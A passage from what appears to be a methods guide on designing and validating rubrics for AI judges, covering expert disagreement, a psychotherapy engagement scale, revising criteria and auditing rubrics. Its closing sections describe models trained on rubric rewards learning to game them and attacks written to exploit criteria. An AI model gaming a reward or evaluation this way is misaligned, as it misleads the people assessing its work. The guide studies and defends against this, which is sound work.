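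Differences in strictness between physicians explained 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to noise in how physicians judged particular cases. This overstates the noise because their model has no term for responses, so the remainder also includes real differences in whether responses meet a criterion. Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, which implies that disagreement makes up roughly 61% of the total variance. Subtracting that and the 15.8% for criteria leaves about 23% for real differences between responses judged on the same criterion.

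A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, so agreement between people is not the ceiling that many researchers take it to be. Suppose every case has a correct verdict and physicians make independent errors. If two physicians disagree on 22% of cases, each must be wrong on 12.6% of them. A perfect judge would then agree with a single physician on 87% of cases, compared with 78% agreement between two physicians. It would agree with the majority of three physicians on 96%.

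*FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, reports a weighted kappa of 0.720 between the judge and the human consensus on the quality of final answers, compared with 0.567 between two people. A consensus is less noisy than one person's scores, so the higher kappa doesn't show that the judge was better than the people. A fair comparison would score the judge and each person against the same labels from other people.

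The ceiling also varies with the task. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), people agreed most with each other, and with a judge, when they rated attempts to generate a given image. Both kinds of agreement were lower on two open-ended tasks that had no target to match. Low agreement with a judge on an open-ended task may therefore reflect the task as much as the judge.

### When experts disagree

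Some disagreements between physicians are avoidable. Borgohain and Mariathas used labels from a separate group process, in which physicians marked why a conversation was uncertain. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous. They disagreed on 13.4% when the medical question had no settled answer, about the same as when there was no uncertainty (13.2%). Adding the patient's age or current medication to a prompt might therefore reduce disagreement more than avoiding contested medical questions would. The improvement may be small, since these labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

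Other disagreements come from inconsistency. No physician in the study judged the same case twice, so the data can't separate lasting differences of opinion from momentary slips. To tell the two apart, a developer can have experts relabel a few dozen responses some weeks later. If the experts often contradict themselves, averaging more labels will help. If they repeat their own verdicts but still disagree with each other, more labels will only measure the split more precisely.

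A lasting disagreement may be legitimate. One physician may want a chatbot to tell every patient with chest pain to go to hospital, while another may want it to ask questions first. The developer then has two reasonable options.

The first option is to choose a standard. A hospital can decide that its chatbot should be cautious, write that into the criterion, and test the judge against labels from experts who apply the policy. Agreement should rise because the experts answer a narrower question. The score then measures compliance with the policy.

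The second option is to keep the disagreement in the data. If six of ten physicians accept a response, the label can be 0.6 instead of MET. A verdict of MET matches six of the physicians' judgments and UNMET matches four, so counting MET as correct and UNMET as an error exaggerates the difference between two judges. Suppose 80% of responses have unanimous labels and the other 20% split six to four. The best possible judge would agree with a randomly chosen physician 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 92% of the time. The developer should report accuracy on the unanimous responses separately, because errors there are much harder to excuse. On the rest, the judge can give a probability, which the developer can compare with the share of physicians who accepted the response.

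This needs more labels per response than usual. In HealthBench, 94.1% of the cases had labels from exactly two physicians, so most disagreements were one-to-one ties, which look the same whether a larger group of experts would split evenly or only one in ten would dissent. With a fixed budget, a developer could get two labels for every response and then send the ties to several more experts.

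## A complete example: 120 questions reduced to eight

*Development and validation of large language model rating scales* (Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues, 2025) combines most of these methods. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B answer 120 questions about transcripts of psychotherapy sessions, used classical statistics to choose eight of the questions, and tested whether those eight measured how engaged patients were in therapy. In rubric terms, the model is the judge, each question is a criterion, and each piece of transcript is a response. The researchers ran the model on their own computer to keep patient data private.

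Because engagement is a quality of the patient rather than the text, the researchers could compare the judge's scores with questionnaires that patients and therapists had filled in.

### Writing and rating the questions

The researchers took their definition of engagement from a model by Holdsworth, Bowen and colleagues (2014), in *Client engagement in psychotherapeutic treatment and associations with client characteristics*. The model separates what leads to engagement (such as motivation and the relationship with the therapist), engagement itself (attendance and effort, in and between sessions) and its outcomes. ChatGPT wrote 120 questions from information about this model in its training data, and the researchers had it list synonyms and related terms to extend the pool. The published procedure doesn't include a review of the questions by an expert panel.

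The transcripts covered 1,131 sessions with 155 patients at a German university clinic. Software transcribed the recordings with a word error rate of about 27%, but the sentences stayed close in meaning to those in manual transcripts. The researchers split the transcripts into 4,574 pieces to fit the judge's input limit. Llama rated every piece on every question from 0 to 100, in separate calls at temperature 0. The roughly 549,000 ratings took about 60 hours.

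An automatic procedure then screened the questions:

| Stage | Rule for keeping a question |
|---|---|
| Distribution | Meets at least two conditions, such as skewness and kurtosis between −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of at least 7 |
| Difficulty | Average rating between 30% and 85% of the maximum |
| Item-total correlation | Above 0.70 |
| Loading on a single factor | At least 0.70 |
| Final choice | Among the eight with the best combined correlations with the validation measures |

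The cut-off of 0.70 for the item-total correlation is much stricter than the usual 0.20 or 0.30. The difficulty rule could also remove useful questions about warning signs. Eberhardt and colleagues hope therapists will use the scale to notice patients who are losing interest, but a question about whether the patient talks of quitting would probably average below 30, so the rule would remove it.

These eight questions remained:

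1. How much effort does the patient put into therapeutic activities between sessions?
2. How consistently does the patient complete homework?
3. How motivated is the patient to complete homework?
4. How accountable is the patient for homework and practice?
5. How often does the patient participate in assigned exercises?
6. How actively does the patient use therapeutic techniques outside sessions?
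7. How well does the patient carry out behavioural changes discussed in therapy?
8. How ready is the patient to engage in each session?

### Keeping selection apart from evaluation

Choosing the best eight of 120 questions makes them look better than they are, because some will have done well by chance. Suppose all 120 sets of ratings were random, unrelated to each other or to motivation. With 155 patients, the eight that correlated best with motivation would have an average correlation of about 0.16, and their mean score would correlate at about 0.4. In new patients, that correlation would be about zero.

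*Cross-validation* guards against this by selecting questions on some patients and evaluating them on others:

1. Divide the patients at random into three groups of about 52, keeping all of a patient's sessions in the same group.
2. Run the whole selection procedure on two of the groups.
3. Calculate reliability, model fit and correlations for the chosen questions in the third group.
4. Repeat until each group has been the test group once, then start again with a new random division, 20 times in all.

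If a patient's sessions were spread across groups, the test would include people who had already influenced the selection.

The researchers also used a bootstrap correction. They drew 1,000 samples of patients with replacement, repeated the analysis on each, and lowered the original results by the average difference. This is a weaker test because each sample overlaps with the original data.

| Statistic | Original sample | Bootstrap-corrected | Cross-validated |
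|---|---|---|---|
| Omega | 0.953 | 0.952 | 0.947 |
| CFI | 0.968 | 0.964 | 0.945 |
| SRMR | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.033 |
| RMSEA | 0.108 | 0.114 | 0.135 |

Omega, which measures internal consistency, hardly fell, so its high value wasn't due to a lucky choice of questions. Across the repeated samples, the procedure also chose the final eight questions more often than any others.

Cross-validation tests the selection procedure more than the final list, because different groups of patients can produce different lists. It also can't detect a problem that affects every group. All the patients came from one clinic, the same judge rated every transcript, and the same measures were used to select the questions and to test the scale.

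### The poor RMSEA

CFI and SRMR indicated a good fit with a single factor, but RMSEA was above the researchers' own limit of 0.08 in all three analyses. They argue that RMSEA tends to exaggerate misfit in models with few degrees of freedom and moderate samples. They cite *The Performance of RMSEA in Models With Small Degrees of Freedom* (Kenny, Kaniskan and McCoach, 2015), which found that RMSEA too often indicated poor fit for correct models when both the degrees of freedom and the sample were small.

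That explanation is weak here. Eight questions have 28 correlations, and a one-factor model estimates eight loadings, which leaves 20 degrees of freedom. With 155 patients, a correct model would have an RMSEA above 0.061 only 5% of the time and above 0.108 less than once in 10,000 samples. Small samples may explain some of the increase to 0.135 in the test groups.

The high loadings are a better explanation. In *Evaluating SEM Model Fit with Small Degrees of Freedom*, Shi, DiStefano and colleagues fitted one-factor models to simulated two-factor data. With four questions and a correlation of 0.6 between the factors, raising the loadings from 0.40 to 0.80 increased RMSEA from 0.058 to 0.374.

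The engagement questions had loadings of about 0.85. If four of them measured one factor and four measured another, and the two factors had a correlation of 0.9, a one-factor model would have an RMSEA of about 0.11. With loadings of 0.6, its RMSEA would be only 0.03. Shi and colleagues think most researchers would ignore the difference between two factors that are so highly correlated. The observed RMSEA therefore suggests that the questions do depart from one factor, but the departure may be harmless. For example, the three questions that mention homework may be especially similar to each other.

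### Whether selection narrowed the construct

Most of the final questions concern homework or other activity between sessions. None asks about the patient's relationship with the therapist or how openly the patient talks in a session, although the original pool covered both alliance and behaviour within sessions. Thew argues in *A model of engagement in psychological therapy* that homework completion and attendance don't capture the full meaning of engagement. By that standard, the selection procedure narrowed the construct that the questions measure.

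Eberhardt and colleagues report that questions about work between sessions were especially good at predicting the validation measures. The judge couldn't observe that work, but patients talk in sessions about what they did and what went wrong. This explanation is plausible, and the questions may make the scale useful for prediction. But doing homework isn't the same as being engaged, and a patient may also score low because the therapist rarely asks about homework.

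The earlier screening stages can narrow a scale too. Suppose 80 of the 120 questions were about homework and 40 were about the relationship with the therapist, and that questions correlated at 0.7 within a subject and 0.3 across subjects. The homework questions would then correlate with the total at 0.79 and the relationship questions at 0.60. A cut-off of 0.70 would remove all 40 relationship questions, even though they measure their subject as well as the homework questions measure theirs. A model can create this imbalance by listing more synonyms for one subject than for another.

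The one-factor model also conflicts with the definition of engagement. Holdsworth and colleagues' model includes its causes, parts and outcomes, and there is no reason to expect all of these to be interchangeable signs of one quality. A developer who wants to keep the broad construct could select a fixed number of questions from each part, for example two each on motivation, the relationship, effort in sessions and effort between them. If the average correlation between those eight questions were 0.5, Cronbach's alpha would still be 0.89.

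Another solution is to keep the eight questions and call the result a measure of engagement with therapy tasks. Shi and colleagues note that short scales suit narrow constructs better than broad ones.

### What an omega of 0.953 shows

A high omega is partly inevitable when one model answers several similar questions about the same text, because a transcription error or a misleading remark about homework can affect most of the answers at once.

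Suppose engagement explains 50% of the variance in each question's ratings, the judge's general impression explains 21%, and the remaining 29% is specific to the question. Omega for eight questions would be 0.95, but engagement would explain only 67% of the variance in the total score. The researchers scored each question in a separate call, which can reduce the general impression's influence on the ratings, known as the halo effect, but may not remove it.

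The prompt may also have increased the consistency, because it required a number for every piece of transcript, even those that contained nothing about homework. Each session's score was the average of about four pieces, so it may partly reflect how much of the conversation was about homework. Eberhardt and colleagues suggest letting the judge mark a piece as "not evaluable" or giving less weight to uninformative pieces.

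The study compared the judge's scores with questionnaires but not with ratings from observers who had read the transcripts. Having people answer the same questions about a sample of transcripts would help to show what the judge's scores have in common. The researchers recommend a comparison with the Treatment Engagement Rating, a specialised questionnaire. They also acknowledge that text leaves out non-verbal cues and anything the patient doesn't express.

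### Convergent evidence without a discriminant test

The total score had moderate correlations with all six validation measures in the full sample:

| Measure | Source | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation at session 15 | Patient | 0.413 |
| Alliance, the working relationship in therapy | Patient | 0.376 |
| Alliance | Therapist | 0.406 |
| Coping with problems, as a proxy for effort in sessions | Patient | 0.337 |
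| Effort between sessions | Therapist | 0.390 |
| Symptoms at session 25 | Patient | −0.304 |

These correlations come from the same patients used to select the questions, so they may be slightly too high. But the correlations with all six measures remained statistically significant in the cross-validated models, which also accounted for repeated sessions or shared therapists.

For the measures taken after every session, the researchers also compared each patient's sessions with one another. When a patient scored higher than usual, the patient tended to report a better alliance and more success in coping, and the therapist tended to report more effort between sessions. Stable differences between patients, such as education, can't explain these results. But the effects were small, and the 95% interval for effort between sessions ran from 0.002 to 0.187.

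The correlation between engagement and later symptoms doesn't show that engagement improved patients' health. Patients with milder symptoms at the start may find homework easier and also have fewer symptoms at session 25.

Eberhardt and colleagues point out that the scale's scores agree with patients' and therapists' ratings about as well as those ratings agree with each other. Patients' and therapists' ratings of alliance, for example, correlated at 0.416. This similar level of agreement is reasonable evidence that the scale measures something relevant to therapy.

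These correlations don't show what the score measures, because all six measures belong to the same theory of engagement, and the study didn't include one that should be unrelated to the score. A judge that rated how talkative or articulate patients were might produce similar correlations. Most of the questions are about work between sessions, yet the score correlated no better with therapists' ratings of that work than with motivation or alliance. With 155 patients, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.390 is about 0.25 to 0.52, so the study is too small to rank these correlations. The therapists also seem not to have distinguished these qualities well, since their ratings of alliance and effort correlated at 0.669.

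*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* did include a discriminant test. Language models rated short personal accounts for several kinds of mental health problem. The ratings' correlation with self-reports averaged 0.42, similar to the highest correlation for engagement. For every kind of problem, the ratings correlated more strongly with self-reports of that problem than with self-reports of the others. A similar test for engagement could compare homework, alliance and talkativeness, each measured by the judge and by people.

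### Using the scale with another judge

The study used only one judge. The researchers suggest comparing several models and think larger ones may be more accurate. They also say the system is easy to update with newer models, but each new judge would need its own validation.

A stricter judge might change which questions are selected. If its ratings were 25 points lower, a question with an average of 52 would drop to 27 and fail the difficulty rule. Comparing difficulties across raters also requires a common scale. *Rating the Raters* (2026) had to use a shared question about sentiment to link the scales it built from model and human ratings.

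The 0-to-100 format may be another source of differences. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that models' scores can shift when only the rating scale changes, and recommends repeating the main analysis with at least one alternative scale. The engagement questions describe only the two ends of the scale, but patients' average scores clustered around 52, with a standard deviation of about 7, and a new judge could interpret the middle of the scale differently.

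As a first test, the new judge could rate all the transcripts on the eight questions, which would take about four hours at Llama's original speed. The researchers could then check whether it ranks patients in the same order as Llama did and whether its scores correlate similarly with the validation measures. Repeating the selection from all 120 questions would show whether homework still dominates the result.

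Other researchers can reuse the questions and code, but the transcripts are confidential, so they would need their own therapy sessions and questionnaires to test the scale. Eberhardt and colleagues call for tests in more diverse populations and settings, because 155 patients is a small sample for validating a scale.

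## Cutting and rewriting criteria, and testing the new version

Item analysis, factor analysis and the validity checks identify criteria with a negative correlation, a high error rate, a near-duplicate or disagreement between judges. The statistics don't show how to fix these problems, and some fixes make a rubric worse.

### A decision for each flagged criterion

The developer should check content before statistics. When Qian and colleagues chose revised criteria by their scores alone, more than one in six failed checks on meaning. Applying those checks first removed all of these and kept about half of the improvement in discrimination and in agreement between judges. A developer can take each flagged criterion through six questions in order:

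1. Is it part of the written definition? If not, delete it, however good its statistics are.
2. Can a program check it? If so, move it to code and test the program against human labels.
3. Do two people who apply the wording reach the same verdicts, and does the judge reach them too? If not, fix the wording.
4. Does another criterion require the same thing? If the human labels for the two almost never differ, merge them.
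5. Would failing it make a response unacceptable whatever else the response does? If so, turn it into a pass-or-fail gate.
6. Is it one of several interchangeable signs of the same quality, and a weak one? If so, delete it. Otherwise, keep it.

A low correlation can justify deletion only at the last question. For the shop's chatbot, the results might be:

| Criterion | Reason for the flag | Finding | Decision |
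|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with a disclaimer | Negative item-rest correlation | Not in the definition | Delete |
| Links to the returns form | Judge wrong on 12% of replies | A program can search for the link | Move to code |
| Names a next step | 30% false accepts | Judge accepts "contact us with any questions" | Fix the wording |
| Answers the question; says whether the item can go back | Verdicts correlate at 0.93 | Human labels differ on 1 reply in 100 | Merge |
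| Return period matches the policy | 97% of replies pass | A wrong period misleads the customer | Gate |
| Says who pays for return postage | Item-rest correlation of 0.08 | Judge is accurate and customers need to know | Keep |

If a reply that fails a gate scores zero, the headphones reply with the wrong return period drops from 0.5 to 0. Gates also increase the effect of the judge's mistakes on scores. With five gates and an independent 5% false-reject rate on each, 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of good replies would score zero. A rubric should therefore have few gates, and the developer should measure the false-reject rate of each one.

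Criteria can be hard to move to code. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model look for matches between 75 criteria and four ready-made programs, which detected repetition, cut-off endings, stray formatting and word overlap with a source. The model found none. A program written for a particular rubric, such as a search for the shop's link, is more likely to match one of its criteria.

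Developers can often fix negatively worded criteria quickly. One HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it does not ask follow-up questions. In a trial by Han and Kim, two judges passed a response that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. One of them correctly explained that the response failed the criterion but still returned "true". A safer design would have the judge decide whether the response asks follow-up questions and have the scoring rule reverse the verdict.

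### New responses for every revision

A developer who tries several wordings on the same labelled responses and picks the one with the fewest errors will tend to underestimate its error rate. Suppose five wordings all have a true error rate of 10%, with independent errors. On 50 responses, the best of the five will appear to have an error rate of about 5%. The developer should use those 50 responses to choose the wording, then estimate its error rate on new responses, preferably to new prompts.

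The judge should score the same new responses with both the old and new versions of the rubric, so that a difference in scores can't come from a difference in the responses. If the judge applies the whole rubric in one call, the developer should compare the verdicts on every criterion, because rewriting one criterion can change the verdicts on the others.

*CoReflect* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations with chatbots, has a judge score them on six criteria, and rewrites the criteria to cover patterns in the results. Over three rounds, weighted kappa between the judge and human annotators rose from 0.44 to 0.59. But the annotators also used the new wording in each round, and the conversations changed too. Without a fixed comparison, the increase could come from clearer criteria, conversations that were easier to score, or narrower questions. For example, one criterion changed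 from general formatting quality to whether the chatbot kept to a format the user had requested earlier. Scoring one set of conversations with the old and new criteria, and comparing both sets of scores with people's overall ratings, would help to separate these explanations.

### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

When several judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be ambiguous. Finding such criteria requires no human labels. Han and Kim tested whether a model could also repair them without labels, using five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

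They used three datasets that already had human labels: SummEval (news summaries), part of HealthBench, and USR (chatbot conversations). The procedure had four steps:

1. A model split each rubric into clauses, except on HealthBench, which already had 34 separate criteria.
2. The judges applied every clause to a fifth of the data, and Han and Kim ranked the clauses by how often pairs of judges disagreed.
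3. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote up to half of the clauses in each rubric, with a maximum of five, starting with the most disputed. It saw the cases on which the judges had split and their reasons. Where possible, the new clause included examples that all the judges had passed or failed.
4. The judges scored the rest of the data with the original and rewritten rubrics.

As a control, the same model also rewrote clauses chosen at random from those it had not selected. Each version had 23 rewritten clauses. The control was needed because any improvement might come simply from adding detail and examples. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation, which took 129,770 requests and cost $237.

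The table shows the changes, with 95% intervals in brackets. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between judges. Agreement with people is measured by a rank correlation for SummEval and USR, and by an F1 score for HealthBench.

| Dataset | Judges' agreement: disputed clauses rewritten vs original | Judges' agreement: disputed vs random clauses rewritten | Agreement with people: disputed clauses rewritten vs original |
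|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses clearly made the judges agree more with each other, while rewriting random clauses did not. The judges' agreement with people did not detectably change, and the interval makes a gain of more than about 0.02 unlikely. No change on the other two datasets was significant after correction for the nine tests. On all three datasets, the judges agreed slightly less with people after the rewrite of disputed clauses than after the rewrite of random ones, although each difference could be due to chance.

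A simple example shows how judges can agree more without becoming more accurate. Suppose 20 of the shop's 100 replies end with "contact us with any questions". Three of five judges count this as a next step, but people don't. On the other 80 replies, everyone agrees. Pairs of judges then agree 88% of the time, and the average judge also agrees with people 88% of the time. A model that sees only the split has to guess which reading is right:

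| Version of the criterion | Agreement between judges | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 88% |
| "Any invitation to contact the shop counts" | 100% | 80% |
| "An invitation to contact the shop doesn't count" | 100% | 100% |

Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what each clause should mean. In the example above, one labelled reply would be enough to choose between the readings.

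The HealthBench result is weaker evidence about the method because the procedure changed only five of the 34 criteria, and those five applied to 15% of the test cases. Three of the five judges and the model that rewrote the clauses were also all Claude models, which may have made the new wording especially easy for those three judges to interpret in the same way.

### Edits that bring judges closer to people

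Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested different kinds of rubric edits. They used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to score student essays and responses to written instructions, and compared the scores with existing human ratings. The table shows some of the rank correlations. For the last column, the judge received three examples, of high, medium and low quality, and extra context where available.

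| Judge and task | All criteria in one call | Separate calls | Separate calls with context and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, word choice in one set of essays | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| Llama, word choice in the same essays | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| GPT-4o, following instructions | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Llama, following instructions | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

Separate calls made the largest difference on the instruction-following task. In a joint call, the judges strongly tended to answer "yes" to every question. Examples helped less reliably. GPT-4o did better on word choice with them, but Llama did significantly worse than with separate calls alone. On the instruction-following task, the examples covered different instructions from the ones the judge was scoring, which may explain why they helped so little.

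Huynh and colleagues also found lower agreement when rubrics were complex and when scores were combined by cautious rules. One such rule ranks an essay above another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This evidence is weaker because the researchers compared tasks that also differed in other ways. The two judges are now old, so a developer should treat these results as a list of edits to try.

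The headings in a rubric can also give the judge useful context. Qian and colleagues altered good responses to violate known criteria, then had two judges identify exactly which criteria were violated. Showing the judge the headings above each criterion raised the share of fully correct answers in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points. Having the judge rule out whole headings first was less accurate than having it check every criterion, because one early mistake could hide several violations.

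### Deleting disputed criteria

Deleting criteria can look more effective than rewriting them. Chen and colleagues' CalibratedRubric, for example, raised the judges' agreement with people by filtering out disputed criteria. This is consistent with Han and Kim's result, because deletion changes which verdicts count. Suppose a judge matches people 90% of the time on seven clear criteria and 60% of the time on three disputed ones, for an average of 81%. Deleting the three disputed criteria raises the average to 90% without making any verdict more accurate. Rewriting keeps all ten criteria, so the average rises only if the new wording matches how people read them.

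The shorter rubric may also measure less, for example if the three disputed criteria were the only ones about tact. Comparing each version's total scores with experts' overall ratings is a fairer test, because those ratings don't change when a criterion is removed. Disagreement between judges is therefore a good reason to reread a criterion, but not to delete it automatically.

### PReMISE: selection by preference and repair against exploits

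Roy and colleagues' system, PReMISE, derives reusable criteria from preference pairs, audits them and repairs some of the faults it finds. It derives the criteria in three steps:

1. For each of 1,000 pairs, a model lists 5 to 15 criteria on which the two responses differ.
2. The system groups similar criteria and has a model merge them, but only if no response could score high on one and low on the other. It repeats this step up to ten times. On one dataset, the pool shrank from 3,151 criteria to 711.
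3. It keeps the criteria that came from many original ones, 40 in this case, and selects 20 that are common and varied in meaning.

The audit has four parts. Three judges check the structure of each criterion, including whether it covers a single behaviour and has a clear scope. Reliability tests measure agreement between judges, changes between runs and the effect of paraphrasing. Tests of preference fit check whether the criteria apply to typical prompts, whether they overlap heavily and whether they predict people's choices. The fourth part tests resistance to responses written to exploit a criterion.

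Roy and colleagues ran the audit on six sources of rubrics and on repaired versions of their own. The table gives some of the results. "Applies" is the share of criteria relevant to a typical prompt in one dataset, and "exploits" is the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Rubric | Structure, out of 5 | Alpha between judges | Applies | Preference accuracy | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 3.44 | 0.558 | 63% | 67.5% | 51.7% |
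| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.319 | 3% | 68.7% | 29.7% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.513 | 40% | 68.2% | 50.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.358 | 75% | 68.1% | 43.9% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.582 | 82% | 68.2% | 33.0% |
| PReMISE | 4.21 | 0.531 | 58% | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| PReMISE, selected by preference | 3.83 | 0.499 | 34% | 68.6% | 43.2% |
| PReMISE, rewritten | 4.39 | 0.519 | 58% | 64.9% | 36.0% |

Of the sources compared, Auto-Rubric was the hardest to exploit and the best at predicting preferences, but judges using it agreed with each other least, and only 3% of its criteria applied to a typical prompt. Inverse Constitutional AI and AgentEval had similar agreement between judges but very different exploit rates, so agreement is a poor guide to how easy a rubric is to exploit.

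The first repair keeps only criteria that tend to favor the response people prefer. A criterion such as length may separate most pairs of responses even though people prefer the longer one only half of the time. PReMISE scores both responses in each pair and drops a criterion if the preferred response doesn't score higher often enough. Accuracy on new pairs rose from 65.0% to 68.6%, averaged over four datasets, three judges and two prompt formats. Most of the gain came from UltraFeedback, where accuracy rose by about 10.6 points, compared with 1 to 2 points on each of the other datasets.

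The same judges were about as accurate with no rubric. In the five combinations of judge and format where the no-rubric test worked properly, they averaged 68.7% without a rubric and 68.5% with the selected criteria. Selection therefore removed criteria that were making the judges less accurate, but the finished rubric didn't help them predict preferences. Such a rubric may still help explain scores. Selection also left fewer criteria that applied to a typical prompt, so a developer should not apply selection to a safety rule that people's preferences ought not to override.

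The second repair targets exploits. For each criterion, one model writes 500 responses designed to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose, such as a response that looks well supported but isn't. The judge scores them from 0 to 10. A different model, which doesn't see the scores, classifies each response that scored at least 7 as an exploit or not. If it finds 232 exploits, the rate is 46.4% of the 500 responses.

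A model then rewrites the criterion using examples of the judge's errors. It can choose from seven kinds of repair, shown here with examples for the shop:

| Repair | Example |
|---|---|
| Limit when the criterion applies | Score this only if the customer asks about a return |
| Exclude surface features | Headings and bullet points earn nothing by themselves |
| Cap the score | Give at most 2 out of 5 if any statement about the policy is false |
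| Split the criterion | Score accuracy and clarity separately |
| Replace an abstract term | Change "handles the return well" to "names the return period and the next step" |
| Describe a known false positive | Naming the policy without giving its terms doesn't count |
| Stop other points from compensating | If the return period is wrong, the total can't exceed 2 |

PReMISE accepts a new version only if it lowers the exploit rate on development data without making scores less reliable. On average, the exploit rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, and reliability (alpha) fell from 0.531 to 0.519. The exploit rate fell on all four datasets, by 6.5 to 15.9 percentage points. When Roy and colleagues allowed reliability to fall further, the exploit rate dropped to 29.9% and alpha to 0.488. The rewritten rubrics also had 18 criteria instead of 20, which may account for part of the change.

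The exact exploit rates are uncertain. In a check of 42 responses against the majority verdict of three people, the model that identified exploits was right about 16 of the 22 responses it flagged and missed three of the 19 real exploits. A more skilful attacker might also find weaknesses that this one didn't.

Stricter scoring could also lower the exploit rate. If a new version takes two points off every response, fewer attacks and fewer good responses will reach 7. Preference accuracy wouldn't change, because the preferred response would still score higher, so a developer who repeats the test should also measure how many good responses still receive high scores.

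### Keeping a finished rubric valid

Scores can shift substantially between versions of the judge model, even if nobody edits the rubric, so the developer should specify an exact version. When the provider retires that version, the developer can check for a shift by having the new one score a fixed set of *anchor responses* with gold labels.

Suppose the shop keeps 50 anchor replies and applies eight criteria to each, for 400 verdicts. Running the old judge a second time changes six verdicts. Switching to a new version changes 30, and 26 of those go from UNMET to MET, so the new judge is more lenient. If most of the changed verdicts match the gold labels, it is also more accurate, but the shop still shouldn't compare its scores directly with last year's.

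Anchors can't show whether the rubric still suits current responses. A better chatbot may pass every criterion, or make a kind of mistake that nobody anticipated. The necessary checks depend on what has changed:

| Change | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| Wording of a criterion | Error rates on new labelled responses |
| Judge version, prompt or settings | Anchors, then error rates on new labelled responses |
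| New chatbot or new kinds of question | Pass rates, item-rest correlations and error rates on a new sample |
| New returns policy | Review of the definition, criteria and gold labels |
| Rubric becomes a training reward | Tests for exploits, then regular checks during training |

If someone uses the anchors to edit the rubric, the developer needs other labelled responses to test the new version.

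### When the score becomes a training reward

Gaps in a rubric are a greater risk when a model is trained on it, because the model can learn to exploit them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose responses became more complete but less concise and less accurate after training. A judge with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. Criteria that reward including certain content carried 90.2% of the rubric's weight, and the model learned to write longer responses with more claims.

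Sometimes the judge is at fault. *MetaRubric* (2026) found that judges gave high scores to empty assurances and generic safety advice when the required content was missing. A stronger judge may catch this, so *Rubric Dropout* (2026) rescored responses every 20 training steps with a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is probably learning to raise the training judge's scores without improving its responses, because a constant difference in severity wouldn't make the two sets of scores move in opposite directions.

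A stronger judge using the same rubric still can't penalise faults the rubric leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that better judges reduced errors on individual criteria but didn't eliminate the preference for the original model in comparisons without the rubric. During training, a developer should therefore also have people or a separate judge compare responses without seeing the rubric.

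*RubricArmor* (2026) distinguishes repairs made before training from protections applied during it. One protection varies the rubric by leaving out a random subset of criteria at each training step. This makes a faulty criterion harder to exploit but doesn't fix it, so a developer may need both repairs and protections.

### A record to publish with the rubric

People who use someone else's rubric need to know what it measures, which judge it works with and what its makers changed. The makers could publish a one-page record like this one, with invented results for the shop:

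| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Returns chatbot rubric 2.1, with the full text and scoring rule attached |
| Construct | How far a reply moves the customer towards the correct outcome under the returns policy |
| Intended use | Comparing chatbot versions on English-language questions; not tested for deciding whether to send a single reply or as a training reward |
| Structure | Formative: six weighted criteria, one gate and one check in code |
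| Origin | 28 drafts by two returns staff and a model; reviewed by five other staff |
| Judge | Exact model version, full prompt, temperature 0, one criterion per call |
| Pilot | 300 replies to 100 questions, from three chatbots |
| Changes after the pilot | Every deletion, merger and new wording, with the reason for each |
| Final test | 100 new replies to 50 new questions, not used for editing |
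| Judge's errors | 4% false accepts and 3% false rejects overall; worst criterion, "names a next step", 9% and 6% |
| Human agreement | Two staff members agreed on 93% of verdicts |
| Validity | Correlation with separate staff members' overall ratings: 0.58 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.70); for reply length alone: 0.21 |
| Exploits | 9 of 60 deliberate attempts passed the gate and scored at least 0.8; staff checked all nine |
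| Known gaps | Few replies about damaged goods |
| Upkeep | 50 anchor replies; retest after any change to the judge, policy or chatbot |
| Contact and date | Person responsible and date of the last full test |
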